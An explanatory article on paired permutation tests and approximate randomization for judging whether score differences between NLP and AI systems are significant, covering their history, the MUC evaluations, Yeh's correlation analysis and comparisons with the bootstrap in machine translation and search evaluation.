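# Approximate randomization and paired permutation tests for comparing NLP and AI systems

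## How the test works: from Fisher to Noreen, 1935–1989

The paired permutation test is a statistical test of whether the difference between two sets of scores on the same items is larger than chance would plausibly produce. When researchers compare two natural language processing (NLP) or other AI systems, the items are the questions, sentences or documents in a test set, and each system has its own set of scores. Approximate randomization is the same test computed from a random sample of the possible rearrangements of the data instead of all of them. Statisticians devised the test in the 1930s for experiments on plants and crops. NLP researchers adopted it in the early 1990s and now use it to compare language models.

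### Two systems and one test set

Suppose system A gets 71% of a test set right and system B gets 69%. A may be better, but B might have scored higher on another few hundred questions of the same kind.

A significance test starts from a null hypothesis, the assumption it tries to reject. Here the null hypothesis is that swapping the two systems' outputs on any item would not change the probability of the data. In *A Comparison of Statistical Significance Tests for Information Retrieval Evaluation*, Smucker, Allan and Carterette (2007) illustrate this for search engines by imagining that a single system N produced both results for every query, and that one was then labelled A and the other B. On one query in their data, A scored 0.499 and B scored 0.577. If the null hypothesis is true, A was equally likely to have scored 0.577 and B 0.499.

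The test statistic is the quantity being tested, usually the difference between the two systems' scores. The p-value is the probability, under the null hypothesis, of a test statistic at least as extreme as the one observed. A two-sided test counts large differences in either direction, while a one-sided test counts only those in a direction the researcher chose beforehand, so its p-value is about half as large. Most researchers reject the null hypothesis when p is at or below 0.05. Rejecting a true null hypothesis is a Type I error, and a valid test keeps the rate of these errors at or below the chosen threshold. The power of a test is the probability that it rejects a false null hypothesis.

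Since both systems face the same items, their scores come in pairs, and it pays to keep them that way. Take these invented scores, out of 50, on five items:

| Item | System A | System B | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 43 | 40 | +3 |
| 2 | 32 | 30 | +2 |
| 3 | 22 | 20 | +2 |
| 4 | 11 | 10 | +1 |
| 5 | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| Total | 108 | 101 | +7 |

The items vary enormously in difficulty, but the two systems score almost the same on each one. If a researcher ignores the pairing and deals the ten scores at random into two groups of five, 214 of the 252 possible deals give totals at least 7 apart. The p-value is therefore 0.85, because the difference between the totals depends mostly on which group gets the easy items. With the pairing intact, the p-value is 0.19, as counted next. Five items are too few to support a conclusion, but pairing removes difficulty from the comparison. The statistician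 Ronald Fisher made the same point about field trials in *The Design of Experiments* (1935): the two members of a pair should be as alike as possible, but conditions can vary from pair to pair without any loss of precision.

### Swapping the outputs

The two-sided test runs as follows.

1. Compute the difference between the two systems' scores on the real outputs.
2. For each item, toss a fair coin. On heads, swap the two systems' outputs for that item; on tails, leave them alone.
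3. Recompute both scores on the rearranged outputs, and take the difference again.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 many times, and count how often the new difference is at least as large as the real one in absolute value.

The p-value is approximately the share of rearrangements counted in the last step. *On Some Pitfalls in Automatic Evaluation and Significance Testing for MT* (Riezler and Maxwell, 2005) describes essentially this procedure for machine translation.

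With $n$ items there are $2^n$ ways to swap or not swap, and when $n$ is small a program can go through all of them and dispense with the coin. For a mean or a total there is a further shortcut. Swapping two outputs turns A's score minus B's into B's minus A's, so a swap only flips the sign of that item's difference. (Scores that are not averages need the full recomputation in step 3.)

The five differences above have absolute values 3, 2, 2, 1 and 1. With plus signs everywhere they sum to 9, and turning any one of them negative lowers the sum by twice its size. The 32 sign patterns give these sums:

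| Sum | ±9 | ±7 | ±5 | ±3 | ±1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patterns with a positive sum | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 5 |
| Patterns with a negative sum | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 5 |

The observed sum is 7. Three patterns reach +7 or more (all plus, or a minus on either of the 1s) and three reach −7 or less. So 6 of the 32 patterns are at least as extreme as the data, and the two-sided p-value is 6/32 = 0.1875. The one-sided value is 3/32.

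Even if A had won on all five items, p could not have fallen below 2/32 = 0.0625, however large the margins, because the all-plus and all-minus patterns would both count. The mathematician E. J. G. Pitman, in *Notes on Non-Parametric Statistical Inference*, states the general rule that no result can be significant at the 5% level with fewer than six pairs. Six pairs that all favor the same system give p = 2/64, or about 0.031.

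Only items on which the systems' scores differ affect the result, so a large test set on which the two systems almost always score the same is effectively a small one. An item with equal scores has a difference of zero, and flipping the sign of zero changes nothing. If two systems score the same on 999 items out of 1,000, half of all rearrangements reproduce the observed difference and the other half reverse it. All of them are as extreme as the data, so p = 1.

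### Right and wrong answers

Many tests of AI systems mark each answer right or wrong. In that case, only the discordant items, which one system gets right and the other gets wrong, affect the result. Suppose A alone is right on seven items and B alone is right on one. These eight items have $2^8 = 256$ sign patterns. One pattern gives A all eight items, eight patterns give A exactly seven, and another nine give B seven or eight. So p = 18/256 = 0.070, regardless of how many other items are in the test set.

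This calculation also gives the probability that eight tosses of a fair coin would split 7–1 or more unevenly. Statisticians already knew it as the exact form of McNemar's test when applied to right and wrong answers, and as the sign test when applied to wins and losses of any kind. Smucker and colleagues describe the sign test as the permutation test whose test statistic is the number of items on which A beats B. For right/wrong scores, once the discordant items are fixed, the number of wins and the difference in accuracy determine each other, so tests based on them must agree.

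For graded scores, the sign test and the permutation test can give very different p-values. Smucker and colleagues compared two search systems from TREC, a series of shared evaluations of search technology, on 50 topics. System A had a mean average precision (a score from 0 to 1 for how well a system ranks relevant documents) of 0.258, and system B had 0.206. A did better on only 29 of the 50 topics, and the sign test gave p = 0.32. The permutation test on the difference in means gave p = 0.0138. The sign test ignores the size of each win, which was most of the evidence in this case.

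The choice of test statistic greatly affects power and leaves room for abuse. The permutation test keeps its Type I error rate with any statistic the researcher chooses beforehand, but not if the researcher tries several and reports the one that came out significant. The textbook chapter *Computer-intensive Tests* calls this practice fraudulent. The sensible choice is the number that the researcher's paper reports.

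### Sampling the swaps

Enumerating every rearrangement soon becomes impractical. Fifty topics allow $2^{50}$ of them, or about $10^{15}$. Smucker and colleagues' program processed 511,000 a second, so it would have needed about seventy years to compare one pair of systems. They drew 100,000 rearrangements at random instead. Of these, 691 gave a difference of at least +0.052, the observed value, and 689 gave −0.052 or less. Together, these 1,380 rearrangements out of 100,000 give the p-value of 0.0138.

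If $R$ is the number of random rearrangements and $c$ the number at least as extreme as the data, the p-value is

$$p = \frac{c+1}{R+1}.$$

The formula adds one to the numerator and denominator because the real data are one of the arrangements that the null hypothesis makes equally likely, so they belong in the list along with the $R$ random ones. If the null hypothesis is true, the real difference is equally likely to take any rank by size among all $R+1$ differences (leaving ties aside), and the chance that it lands among the top $k$ is exactly $k/(R+1)$. *Exact testing with random permutations* (2014) explains that once the unswapped data join the random draws, the corrected formula is the proportion of differences at least as large as the real one.

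Using the plain proportion $c/R$ as the p-value, instead of $(c+1)/(R+1)$, makes Type I errors more frequent. Phipson and Smyth (2010) show in *Permutation P-values Should Never Be Zero* that, at a threshold $\alpha$, the true error rate is then $(\lfloor R\alpha \rfloor + 1)/(R+1)$, where the half-brackets mean rounding down. For 100 rearrangements and a threshold of 0.05, that is 6/101, or 5.9%. For 10,000, the excess is negligible in a single comparison. It matters more with many comparisons, because the plain proportion can be exactly zero, and a p-value of zero stays significant after any correction for the number of tests. In Phipson and Smyth's example of 30,000 genes with 1,000 random permutations each, about 30 genes will get a p-value of zero even if none has any effect.

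A program that draws each rearrangement independently at random may draw the same one twice, or draw the original data again. The formula then gives a p-value that is slightly too high, which makes the test conservative. This error matters only when there are few distinct rearrangements, and then it is easy to list them all.

The sampled p-value also carries some noise of its own, since another run with other coin tosses will give a slightly different count. Its relative standard error is

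$$\sqrt{\frac{1-p}{pR}}.$$

For p = 0.05 the fraction is 19/R, so about 1,900 rearrangements reduce the error to 10%, and estimates typically fall between 0.045 and 0.055. Smucker and colleagues apply the formula to one-sided p-values, so they halve p when the test is two-sided. Halving p requires more rearrangements than necessary if the program counts both directions at once, as in the procedure above, because the count then depends on the full two-sided p.

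Whether 10% is good enough depends on how close the result is to the threshold. *Computer-intensive Tests* calculates how many rearrangements are needed for the sampled p-value to fall below 0.05 with 99% probability. If the true p-value is 0.01, 34 are enough. At 0.04 it takes 2,079, and at 0.049 it takes 252,189. Few conclusions should depend on the difference between 0.049 and 0.05, but rearrangements are quick to compute, and a researcher who uses 10,000 or more will seldom have to worry about this source of error. For many common scores, fast methods can now compute the exact p-value without sampling.

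### What makes the swaps equally likely

The test depends on the $2^n$ arrangements being equally probable under the null hypothesis. Fisher's justification for this was physical. His example was an experiment in which Charles Darwin grew maize from cross-fertilised and self-fertilised seed in 15 pairs. The crossed plant was taller in 13 pairs, and the differences summed to 314 eighths of an inch. Fisher counted how many of the 32,768 possible sign patterns would give a sum at least as large, and found 863 in each direction, or 5.267% in all. Student's t test, the standard method, which assumes that the differences follow a normal distribution, gave just under 5%. Fisher wanted to show this close agreement. He offered the count as a check on the t test, and in a later edition he complained of the "extravagant claims" that others had made for tests of this type.

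If an experimenter tosses a coin to decide which of the two sites in a pot the crossed plant will occupy, and crossing has no effect on growth, then the coin alone determines the sign of that pair's difference. Tossing the coin for each pair makes every pattern of signs equally likely. Darwin did not assign the sites at random, which Fisher called the one flaw in Darwin's procedure. According to *Fisher's randomization test and Darwin's data*, Darwin's own description suggests that the plants were not even true pairs, so the test did not suit the experiment Fisher used to introduce it.

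Pitman distinguished this argument from a second one. In what he called the closed form of the test, only the labels on the plants vary. The null hypothesis is that the labels are meaningless, and a significant result is evidence against it. The open form involves no random allocation. It treats the differences as a sample from a population, and the null hypothesis is that this population is symmetrical about zero, so that +3 is as probable as −3. Once the sizes of the differences are fixed, all sign patterns are again equally likely, so the calculation is the same.

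Hemerik and Goeman (2020), in *Another Look at the Lady Tasting Tea and Differences Between Permutation Tests*, propose reserving "randomisation tests" for tests based on random assignment and "permutation tests" for those based on sampling from populations, though they concede that usage is chaotic. In their proof for the permutation test, swapping any items in a rearranged data set gives another of the same $2^n$ data sets, so every arrangement is compared with the same list. At most a share α of the arrangements can rank in the top α of that list, so if all are equally likely, the real data will be among them with probability at most α. The proof fails if applying one allowed rearrangement after another can produce one that isn't allowed. Hemerik and Goeman warn against "balanced" permutations, which move exactly half of each of two groups into the other and tend to produce far too many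 false positives. Always swapping exactly half the items in a paired test, which may seem fairer than flipping a coin for each, would lose the guarantee for the same reason.

Comparisons of AI systems rest on the second argument. Both systems answer every question, so nobody assigns questions to systems at random. The swaps are justified because the data are exchangeable under the null hypothesis, meaning that swapping the labels A and B does not change the data's joint probability distribution. *What is a randomization test?* proposes the name "quasi-randomization test" for tests that depend on a theoretical model in this way. By that standard, "approximate randomization" is a slightly misleading name for what NLP researchers do, because the only randomness they introduce is in choosing which swaps to try.

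Smucker and colleagues count it as an advantage that the test does not require the items to be a random sample, which matters for TREC because its organisers pick topics by hand. But without random sampling or random assignment, the equal probabilities have to come from the null hypothesis and its imaginary system N, and that hypothesis is stronger than "A and B are equally good on average". Two systems could have the same average while A usually wins by a little and occasionally loses by a lot. They would not be exchangeable, so rejecting the null hypothesis would be correct but misleading about which system is better. Pitman showed that this matters less as the data grow. With many independent differences that average zero, the test on their sum rejects at close to its nominal rate even if the differences are not symmetrical. On a large test set, a small p-value for a difference in means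 can therefore be read as evidence about the means. On a dozen items, it is less clear whether a rejection reflects a difference in means or some other difference between the systems.

### From tables to personal computers

The idea of sampling the rearrangements is almost as old as the test. Berry (2014), in *A Chronicle of Permutation Statistical Methods*, traces it to the early 1930s, when T. Eden and F. Yates used a random sample of permutations on measurements of wheat shoots. In three papers published in 1937 and 1938, Pitman turned Fisher's check into a general method. His tests for two samples, correlation and the analysis of variance assumed nothing about the shape of the population. Pitman wrote in the first paper that the idea seemed to be implicit in Fisher's work, a sentence he still regretted in 1986: "I wanted to say I really was doing something new." Meyer Dwass published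 the theory of randomly drawn permutations in 1957, in a paper that Phipson and Smyth describe as hard going for applied statisticians.

For decades, though, these tests required too much calculation for ordinary use. Researchers relied on the t test, or on methods such as the sign test and Wilcoxon's 1945 test. Wilcoxon's test replaces the differences with their ranks, so that one printed table works for every data set.

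Cheap computers removed the obstacle, and Noreen (1989) wrote *Computer-Intensive Methods for Testing Hypotheses* for statisticians and non-statisticians who owned a computer. The book starts with approximate randomization, then covers Monte Carlo sampling and the bootstrap, a rival method that Noreen had reservations about. Its programs were short enough to type in and ran on most personal computers of the time. Readers with an unusual score could replace the lines that computed the test statistic and leave the shuffling and counting unchanged.

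## First uses in language processing: precision and F-score, 1991–2000

Noreen's method let users choose the test statistic, which suited language researchers because several of the scores they report are not averages over items. Precision is the share of a system's answers that are correct. Recall is the share of the answers in a reference key that the system finds. A system that answers only when its confidence is high tends to have high precision and low recall, so researchers often combine the two in the F-score, their harmonic mean.

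### Scores that are not averages

Take two systems that extract facts from two messages, with these invented results:

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Message 1 | 1 of 1 correct | 1 of 2 correct |
| Message 2 | 10 of 20 correct | 12 of 18 correct |
| Total | 11 of 21 correct | 13 of 20 correct |
| Precision | 52.4% | 65.0% |

B's precision is 12.6 points higher. But if a researcher computes precision separately for each message and averages the results, A's average is 75% and B's is 58%, because message 1 now counts as much as message 2 despite having far fewer answers. A paired t test on the message precisions compares these averages, so it tests a different quantity from the one the researcher reports. In this case, the two differences have opposite signs.

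The permutation test needs a small change. When it would have flipped the sign of an item's difference, the program instead swaps the two systems' counts for that item. It then adds up each system's counts over the whole test set and recomputes the score. Swapping message 1 in this example gives A 11 correct out of 22 and B 13 out of 19, which increases B's lead to 18.4 points. Flipping the signs of item differences would have given the wrong answer because the swap changes both denominators.

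The F-score needs three counts per item: the correct answers $C$, the system's outputs $O$ and the answers in the reference key $K$. Precision is $C/O$ and recall is $C/K$, so

$$F = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}} = \frac{2C}{O+K},$$

with each count summed over the test set. BLEU, a standard score for machine translation, also pools its counts over all sentences, so the same method works there.

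When the task is to answer yes or no to each item, there is a shortcut, which Takamura (2015), in *A Note on Approximate Randomization Test of F-measure*, sets out. An item falls into one of eight cases, depending on the correct answer and the two systems' answers. Swaps matter only in the four cases where the systems disagree, and all items within a case have the same effect on the score. The program can therefore draw the number of swaps in each of the four cases from a binomial distribution, without tossing a coin for every item. (One inequality in the note is the wrong way round. A program that follows it literally will count the small differences instead of the large ones.)

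### The Message Understanding Conferences

The first large use of the test in language processing was at the Message Understanding Conferences (MUC), a series of shared evaluations that a US Navy laboratory organised. For MUC-3, in May 1991, 15 systems processed 100 unseen news reports, or "messages", about terrorism in Latin America. For each relevant attack, a system had to fill in a template with details such as the date, the perpetrators and the targets. The leading systems had recall of 40–50% and precision of 55–65%.

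The MUC-3 organisers could not tell which differences between systems were meaningful. Sundheim (1993) acknowledges in *Overview of the Fourth Message Understanding Evaluation and Conference* that there were no grounds for calling a system with 50% recall and precision significantly better than one with 48% on both. For MUC-4, in 1992, the organisers added the F-score and approximate randomization to the official procedure.

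Chinchor, Lewis and Hirschman (1993), in *Evaluating Message Understanding Systems*, also applied the test to the MUC-3 results, comparing all 105 pairs of systems on recall and precision. For each message, they recorded how many slot fills were possible, how many the system produced, how many were correct, and how many were partially correct, which earned half credit. For each pair, their program made 9,999 random rearrangements by swapping the two systems' four counts message by message, and the whole analysis took less than a day.

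The number of pairs that differed significantly depended on the threshold:

| Threshold | Differ in both recall and precision | Differ in one | Differ in neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 62 | 41 | 2 |
| 0.01 | 33 | 60 | 12 |

A gap that was significant for one pair of systems was not always significant for another, so no fixed margin in percentage points can serve as a rule for significance. The p-value also depends on how consistently one system leads. Chinchor and colleagues give a hypothetical example in which system A gets 15 of 20 answers right on each of 50 messages. System C gets 18 of 20 right on every message, and its p-value against A is practically zero. System B matches A on every message except one, where it gets nothing right. B's precision is 1.5 points lower than A's, but p = 1, as with any two systems that differ on a single item.

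At later conferences, Chinchor reported the results as groups of systems that did not differ significantly at the 0.01 level. In MUC-6, the task of marking names in text attracted 20 entries, with F-scores from 96.42 down to 2.38. *Statistical Significance of MUC-6 Results* reports that the two lowest systems differed significantly from each other and from all the rest, and that the two above them formed a separate group. Higher up, the groups overlapped too much for a clean ranking. The first system in such a list may not differ significantly from the second, or the second from the third, even though the first differs significantly from the third. Chinchor writes that systems in the same group got their different scores "just by chance". This goes too far, because a test can easily miss a real difference, particularly at a threshold as strict as 0.01.

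The test also gave the organisers a way to compare scoring methods. In MUC-5, 13 systems extracted information about joint ventures from English text. Chinchor's *The Statistical Significance of the MUC-5 Results* reports that the test found 55 distinctions among them with a score based on errors per response, but only 29 with a score that ignored spurious output. This is a good argument for the first score if spurious output matters to users, as the organisers believed. A score can also separate systems consistently on something unimportant, so sensitivity alone would not be enough to justify choosing it.

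### What correlated results do to a test

The MUC evaluations compared systems from different laboratories. Most researchers have narrower questions, such as whether a new method beats their existing one. In the 1990s, they often used tests that treat the two sets of results as independent. *More accurate tests for the statistical significance of result differences* (Yeh, 2000) measured how inaccurate that assumption was.

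If two results have standard deviations $s_1$ and $s_2$ and correlation $r$, the standard deviation of their difference is

$$s_d = \sqrt{s_1^2 + s_2^2 - 2 r s_1 s_2}.$$

A test that assumes independence leaves out the last term. When $r$ is positive, the test therefore overestimates $s_d$ and understates the significance of the difference. If the two standard deviations are equal, it overestimates $s_d$ by a factor of $1/\sqrt{1-r}$.

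Yeh tested programs that find grammatical relations, such as the subject or object of a verb, on a test set containing 748 relations. Yeh first compared two programs trained on the same data, one that used stored examples and one that used learned rules. Yeh scored each relation 1 if a program found it and 0 if not, then correlated the two programs' scores on ten subsets of the relations. One correlation was −0.05, the other nine were between 0.29 and 0.53, and the median of all ten was 0.38. When Yeh compared variants of the rule-based program with one another, all 40 correlations were positive, and 13 were 0.80 or higher.

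| Correlation | Overestimate of the standard deviation |
|---|---|
| 0.38 | 27% |
| 0.50 | 41% |
| 0.80 | 124% |

If two systems' results have a correlation of 0.50, a test that treats them as independent requires a 41% larger difference to reach the same level of significance as a test that accounts for the correlation. The loss of power is greatest when a researcher compares a system with a slightly altered version of itself, which is probably the most common comparison in the field.

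Paired tests avoid the problem because they use the difference between the programs on each item. Yeh recommended the sign test for recall, since a program either finds a relation or misses it. Precision and the F-score have no such simple test, because their denominators depend on how many responses each program gives. Yeh used approximate randomization for these.

### Yeh's worked example

The example compares two methods of finding modifiers, such as the words that say when something happened. There are 103 to find. Some responses are correct and others are spurious:

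| | Both methods | Method I only | Method II only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 19 | 28 | 6 |
| Spurious | 5 | 43 | 9 |

Method I gave 95 responses, 47 of them correct, and method II gave 39, 25 of them correct. Method I found more modifiers, but method II had higher precision.

The 24 responses that both methods gave remain assigned to both. The program assigns each of the other 86, which came from only one method, to method I or method II at random and recomputes the three scores. If the assignment splits the correct and the spurious responses evenly, each method gets 17 correct and 26 spurious responses in addition to the shared 24. Both then have a precision of 36/67, or 53.7%, so the difference in precision is zero.

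Yeh enumerated every assignment when there were 20 responses or fewer to shuffle. With 86 that was out of the question, so the program drew 1,048,576 assignments at random (the number is $2^{20}$). It counted those in which the leading method's advantage was at least as large as in the real data:

| | Method I | Method II | Assignments counted | One-sided p at most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | 45.6% | 24.3% | 96 | 0.00009 |
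| F-score | 47.5% | 35.2% | 14,794 | 0.014 |
| Precision | 49.5% | 64.1% | 25,770 | 0.025 |

So method I is significantly better on recall and F-score, and method II on precision. Yeh worried about faulty random number generators, and checked the results with a second run of the same length and a sign test on recall. Only the 34 correct responses that just one of the methods gave affect the difference in recall, so the sign test's p-value is the probability of getting at least 28 heads in 34 tosses of a fair coin, which is 0.000098. This is slightly above the supposed upper limit of 0.00009 because a sampled p-value is noisy.

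A chi-squared test, which treats the two methods' responses as independent, gave a p-value between 0.10 and 0.20 on the same precision figures. The two-sided randomization test, the fair comparison, gave a p-value below 0.04. A researcher who used chi-squared would have concluded that the difference in precision could easily be due to chance.

The p-value of 0.025 for precision is probably somewhat too low as evidence about precision alone. All three p-values test the same null hypothesis, that the two methods are interchangeable, and the recall result is already strong evidence against it. Random assignment gives each method about 67 responses, but they actually gave 95 and 39. The difference between two precisions varies more by chance when one of them is based on only 39 responses than when both are based on about 67.

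### Responses, sentences or documents

Yeh swapped single responses, whereas the MUC organisers swapped all of a system's output for a message. The choice of what to swap can greatly change the p-value.

Suppose five documents each mention one unusual name four times. A system that recognises the name gets all four mentions right, and a system that doesn't gets all four wrong. System A alone recognises the name in four of the documents, and B alone in the fifth. If a program swaps single mentions between the systems, there are 20 discordant items, split 16–4, and the two-sided p-value is 0.012. If it swaps whole documents, the split is 4–1 and p = 0.375. The second p-value is the right one because the systems had only five separate chances to differ. Swapping single mentions mostly produces splits close to 10–10, with each system recognising a name in one line and missing it in the next.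 These systems would never do that, so comparing the real result with such splits makes it look more extreme than it is.

Winkler, Webster and colleagues (2015), in *Multi-level block permutation*, state the general principle for brain-imaging studies, where several measurements may come from one person or one family. The test should count only rearrangements that preserve the dependence in the original data, so dependent observations have to move together as a block. *Increasing the reliability of data analysis of functional magnetic resonance imaging* reports a simulation with series of 420 measurements for 500 variables at once, and a correlation of 0.4 between neighbouring measurements. When the test shuffled measurements singly, it found at least one false positive in 81% of runs, against an intended 5%. With blocks of five the rate fell to 11.3%, and with blocks of 20 to 5.4%. These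 figures are for brain imaging and cover 500 variables together, but shuffling dependent observations from news reports singly is the same error.

Swapping single responses can also produce output that no system could have given. *BioCreAtIvE Task 1A* (Yeh, Morgan and colleagues, 2005) used Yeh's method to compare programs that mark gene names in biology papers. The comparison was complicated because the answer key accepted alternatives, such as "FGF-2" for "LMW FGF-2", and no program could submit overlapping responses. If one program marks the short form and the other the long form, shuffling the two responses separately may assign both to the same program. Swapping whole sentences would avoid this.

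Chinchor and colleagues considered three units for MUC-3: slots (at least 2,771), templates (at least 163) and messages (exactly 100). They called the best level for observing such systems an open question, but chose messages because there were fewest of them and their number was the same for every system. The numbers of slots and templates varied because optional ones counted only if a system filled them.

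Larger units reduce the test's power because there are fewer of them. With only five documents, no outcome could reach the 5% level. A sensible rule is to swap the smallest units that are plausibly independent. In machine translation, that may be the sentence if the system translates each sentence separately. If the same names or events recur throughout a text, it may be the document.

Even whole documents may not be independent. Chinchor and colleagues found that of the 128 filled templates in the MUC-3 key, at least 30 described the same real event as another template, sometimes in a different message. This did little harm if the systems' success depended on the wording of a report, but if it depended on the event, the test set was effectively smaller than 100 messages, and some chance differences may have appeared significant. Yeh acknowledged that every test in the 2000 paper, including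 randomization, had the same weakness. A word that appears once in a text is much more likely to appear again, so success on one test item may predict success on the next. Yeh left the effect on the p-values for future work.

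## The comparison with the bootstrap, 2004–2018

BLEU is not an average over sentences, so researchers in machine translation faced the same problem as Chinchor and Yeh. Most of them solved it with the bootstrap, which repeatedly draws test items with replacement to estimate how much a score varies. In 2005, Riezler and Maxwell reported that the bootstrap finds significant differences too easily, and many later papers cited them for this claim. Their data do not support it, although the bootstrap has a small bias when there are few test items.

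### Redrawing items instead of swapping outputs

Approximate randomization keeps every item and randomly reassigns the two outputs for each item between the systems, while the bootstrap leaves each output with its system and resamples the items with replacement. In the first example, A's score minus B's on the five items was +3, +2, +2, +1 and −1, for a total of 7. One bootstrap draw might contain the first item twice, the fourth once and the fifth twice, for a total of 5. There are $5^5 = 3{,}125$ equally likely draws.

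*Statistical Significance Tests for Machine Translation Evaluation* (Koehn, 2004) proposed paired bootstrap resampling, which counts how often each system scores higher across random draws from the test set. If one system scores higher in at least 95% of the draws, Koehn concludes that it is better at the 95% level. In the example, A passes because it scores higher in 3,054 draws, or 97.7%. The permutation test on the same data gave a one-sided p-value of 0.094, which is not significant at that level.

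The bootstrap assumes that redrawing items from one test set is as good as drawing new ones from an infinite supply. Koehn checked this on 30,000 sentences of European Parliament proceedings, which several systems had translated into English, each from a different language. He treated the BLEU score on all 30,000 as the true score. The Spanish system was 2 points better than the Danish one, and the bootstrap detected this in 65 of 100 samples of 300 sentences. The Portuguese system was half a point better than the Danish one, and the bootstrap reached 12 correct conclusions and one wrong one. Over many such comparisons, conclusions with a confidence of 90–94.9% were correct 95% of the time. These results are encouraging, but they do not measure the Type I error rate, because no two systems were equally good.

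In the same data, the Spanish system's BLEU score ranged from 21% to 37% across blocks of 300 consecutive sentences, but only from 27% to 31% across samples spread over the whole collection. Neighbouring sentences are similar in difficulty, so a bootstrap that resamples individual sentences from a continuous text can understate the uncertainty, as can a permutation test that swaps the systems' outputs one sentence at a time.

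### The shift method and Noreen's objection

The shift method turns the bootstrap into a test of a null hypothesis. It subtracts the mean of the resampled differences from each one, which centres them on zero, and counts those at least as far from zero as the observed difference. In the example, the resampled totals centre on 7 before the shift, so a resample counts if its total is at least 14 (11 resamples) or at most 0 (71 resamples). The two-sided p-value is 82/3,125 = 0.026, compared with 0.19 for the permutation test.

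Noreen objected that shifting a distribution corrects its position but not its shape. If the resampled differences have a different shape from the one chance would produce under the null hypothesis, the test may reject for that reason alone. In an extreme case, A wins by exactly 2 points on each of five items. Every draw then totals 10, every shifted total is zero, and the p-value is zero, whereas the permutation test gives 2/32.

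For totals and means, it is easy to calculate how much narrower the bootstrap distribution is. If $d_i$ is the difference on item $i$, the variances of the total are

$$\text{swapping: } \sum d_i^2 \qquad\qquad \text{redrawing: } \sum d_i^2 - \frac{\left(\sum d_i\right)^2}{n}.$$

In the example these are 19 and 9.2. The second is smaller because redrawing measures the spread of the differences around their own mean rather than around zero, as swapping does. The gap shrinks quickly as the test set grows. For a difference of two standard errors, roughly the threshold of significance, the bootstrap's standard deviation is about 4% smaller than the permutation test's with 50 items and 0.1% smaller with 2,000.

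### Five comparisons of translation systems

Riezler and Maxwell compared the two methods on 2,000 short sentences. They built six variants of a translation system that were meant to be equally good. The first left out redundant features, and the other five included slightly different sets of them. They scored the variants with NIST, a relative of BLEU that gives more weight to rare word sequences, and compared the first variant with each of the others:

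| Systems | Randomization | Bootstrap | Bootstrap, doubled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | .03 | .014 | .028 |
| 1 and 3 | .025 | .013 | .026 |
| 1 and 4 | .05 | .028 | .056 |
| 1 and 5 | .079 | .039 | .078 |
| 1 and 6 | .028 | .013 | .026 |

Riezler and Maxwell set a significance threshold of 0.015 to allow for making five comparisons. At that threshold, the bootstrap found three significant differences and approximate randomization found none. Since the systems were supposed to be equivalent, Riezler and Maxwell counted these three as Type I errors. They recommended approximate randomization, with stricter thresholds than were usual in machine translation.

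The last column shows the flaw in this argument. Graham, Mathur and Baldwin (2014), in *Randomized Significance Tests in Machine Translation*, noticed that the published bootstrap procedure takes the absolute value of each resampled difference before shifting it, but not afterwards. Differences below the mean become negative and can never count as extreme. This makes the procedure effectively one-sided, while the randomization test is two-sided. Doubling the bootstrap p-values makes them comparable, and the gap almost disappears. In two of the five comparisons, the bootstrap then has the higher p-value.

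Graham and colleagues left open whether the error was only in the printed procedure or also in the program that produced the numbers. It seems to have been in the program too, since the randomization value is between 1.8 and 2.2 times the bootstrap value in every row. With 2,000 sentences, the two distributions differ far too little in width to explain a factor of two.

Even without this error, five comparisons that all involve system 1 could not establish a Type I error rate. If system 1 happened to do badly on these sentences, or really was slightly different, all five p-values would be low together. If the null hypothesis were true and the comparisons were independent, the p-values would be spread roughly evenly between 0 and 1. Here even the randomization p-values are all below 0.08, and four of the five are significant at the 0.05 level, so those four would count as Type I errors by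 the standard applied to the bootstrap.

### Larger comparisons

Smucker and colleagues had already compared the tests on a much larger scale, using 18,820 pairs of search results from TREC. They excluded the pairs for which every test gave p < 0.0001, which left 11,986. On these, the root mean square difference between the randomization and bootstrap p-values was 0.011. By the same measure, both were within 0.007 of the t-test p-values, while the Wilcoxon p-values differed from all three by 0.153. For the pair of systems described earlier, the randomization test gave a p-value of 0.0138, the bootstrap 0.0107 and the t test 0.0153.

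Smucker and colleagues preferred randomization mainly because the bootstrap p-values were slightly but systematically lower than the others. They also disliked that the bootstrap has many variants, which a researcher may need expert guidance to choose among, and that it assumes topics are a random sample. They quoted the textbook by Bradley Efron, who invented the bootstrap, and Robert Tibshirani, which advises using a permutation test when there is something to permute.

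Real systems cannot show which test is right when two tests disagree, because nobody knows which systems are truly equal. Parapar, Losada and colleagues (2019), in *Using Score Distributions to Compare Statistical Significance Tests for Information Retrieval Evaluation*, objected to treating the permutation test as the standard for judging others, since it too makes Type I errors at its nominal rate. Simulation avoids the problem. Urbano, Lima and Hanjalic (2019), in *Statistical Significance Testing in Information Retrieval*, fitted statistical models to pairs of TREC systems, gave both systems in each pair the same distribution of scores, and generated results on new topics. Any significant difference was then an error. With 50 topics, the two-sided error rates were:

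| Threshold | Permutation test | t test | Shift method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 5% | 5% | 5.9% |
| 0.01 | 1% | 1% | 1.4% |

The excess shrank as the number of topics grew, as expected from the calculation of the variances. The bootstrap also had slightly more power, but Urbano and colleagues did not consider this a real gain because it came with extra errors, and they recommended abandoning the shift method.

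Parapar and colleagues found the opposite in their own simulation, where the bootstrap made few Type I errors and had the least power. This is hard to reconcile with the lower p-values Smucker and colleagues observed. One difference between the simulations is that Parapar and colleagues simulated new results for the same topics. As Urbano and colleagues point out, researchers usually want to know how two systems would compare on new topics, so the simulation with new topics is more relevant.

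In machine translation, where test sets are larger, the choice of test made almost no difference. Graham and colleagues applied one-sided versions of approximate randomization, the shift method and Koehn's paired bootstrap to the systems in a 2012 shared evaluation. They ran each test with four automatic scores, including BLEU and NIST. At the 0.05 level, the three tests led to the same conclusions for every score.

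To compare these conclusions with human judgements, Graham and colleagues collected more than 140,000 ratings of adequacy and fluency. With BLEU, the tests agreed with the human evaluation on 53 of 66 pairs of Spanish-to-English systems (80%), but on only 34 of 55 pairs in the other direction (62%). The confidence interval for the second figure was 48% to 75%, so they could not rule out that the agreement was no better than chance. All three tests had the same accuracy because the errors came from BLEU. A significance test can show that one system's BLEU score is reliably higher, but not that its translations are better.

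### Equal averages and interchangeable systems

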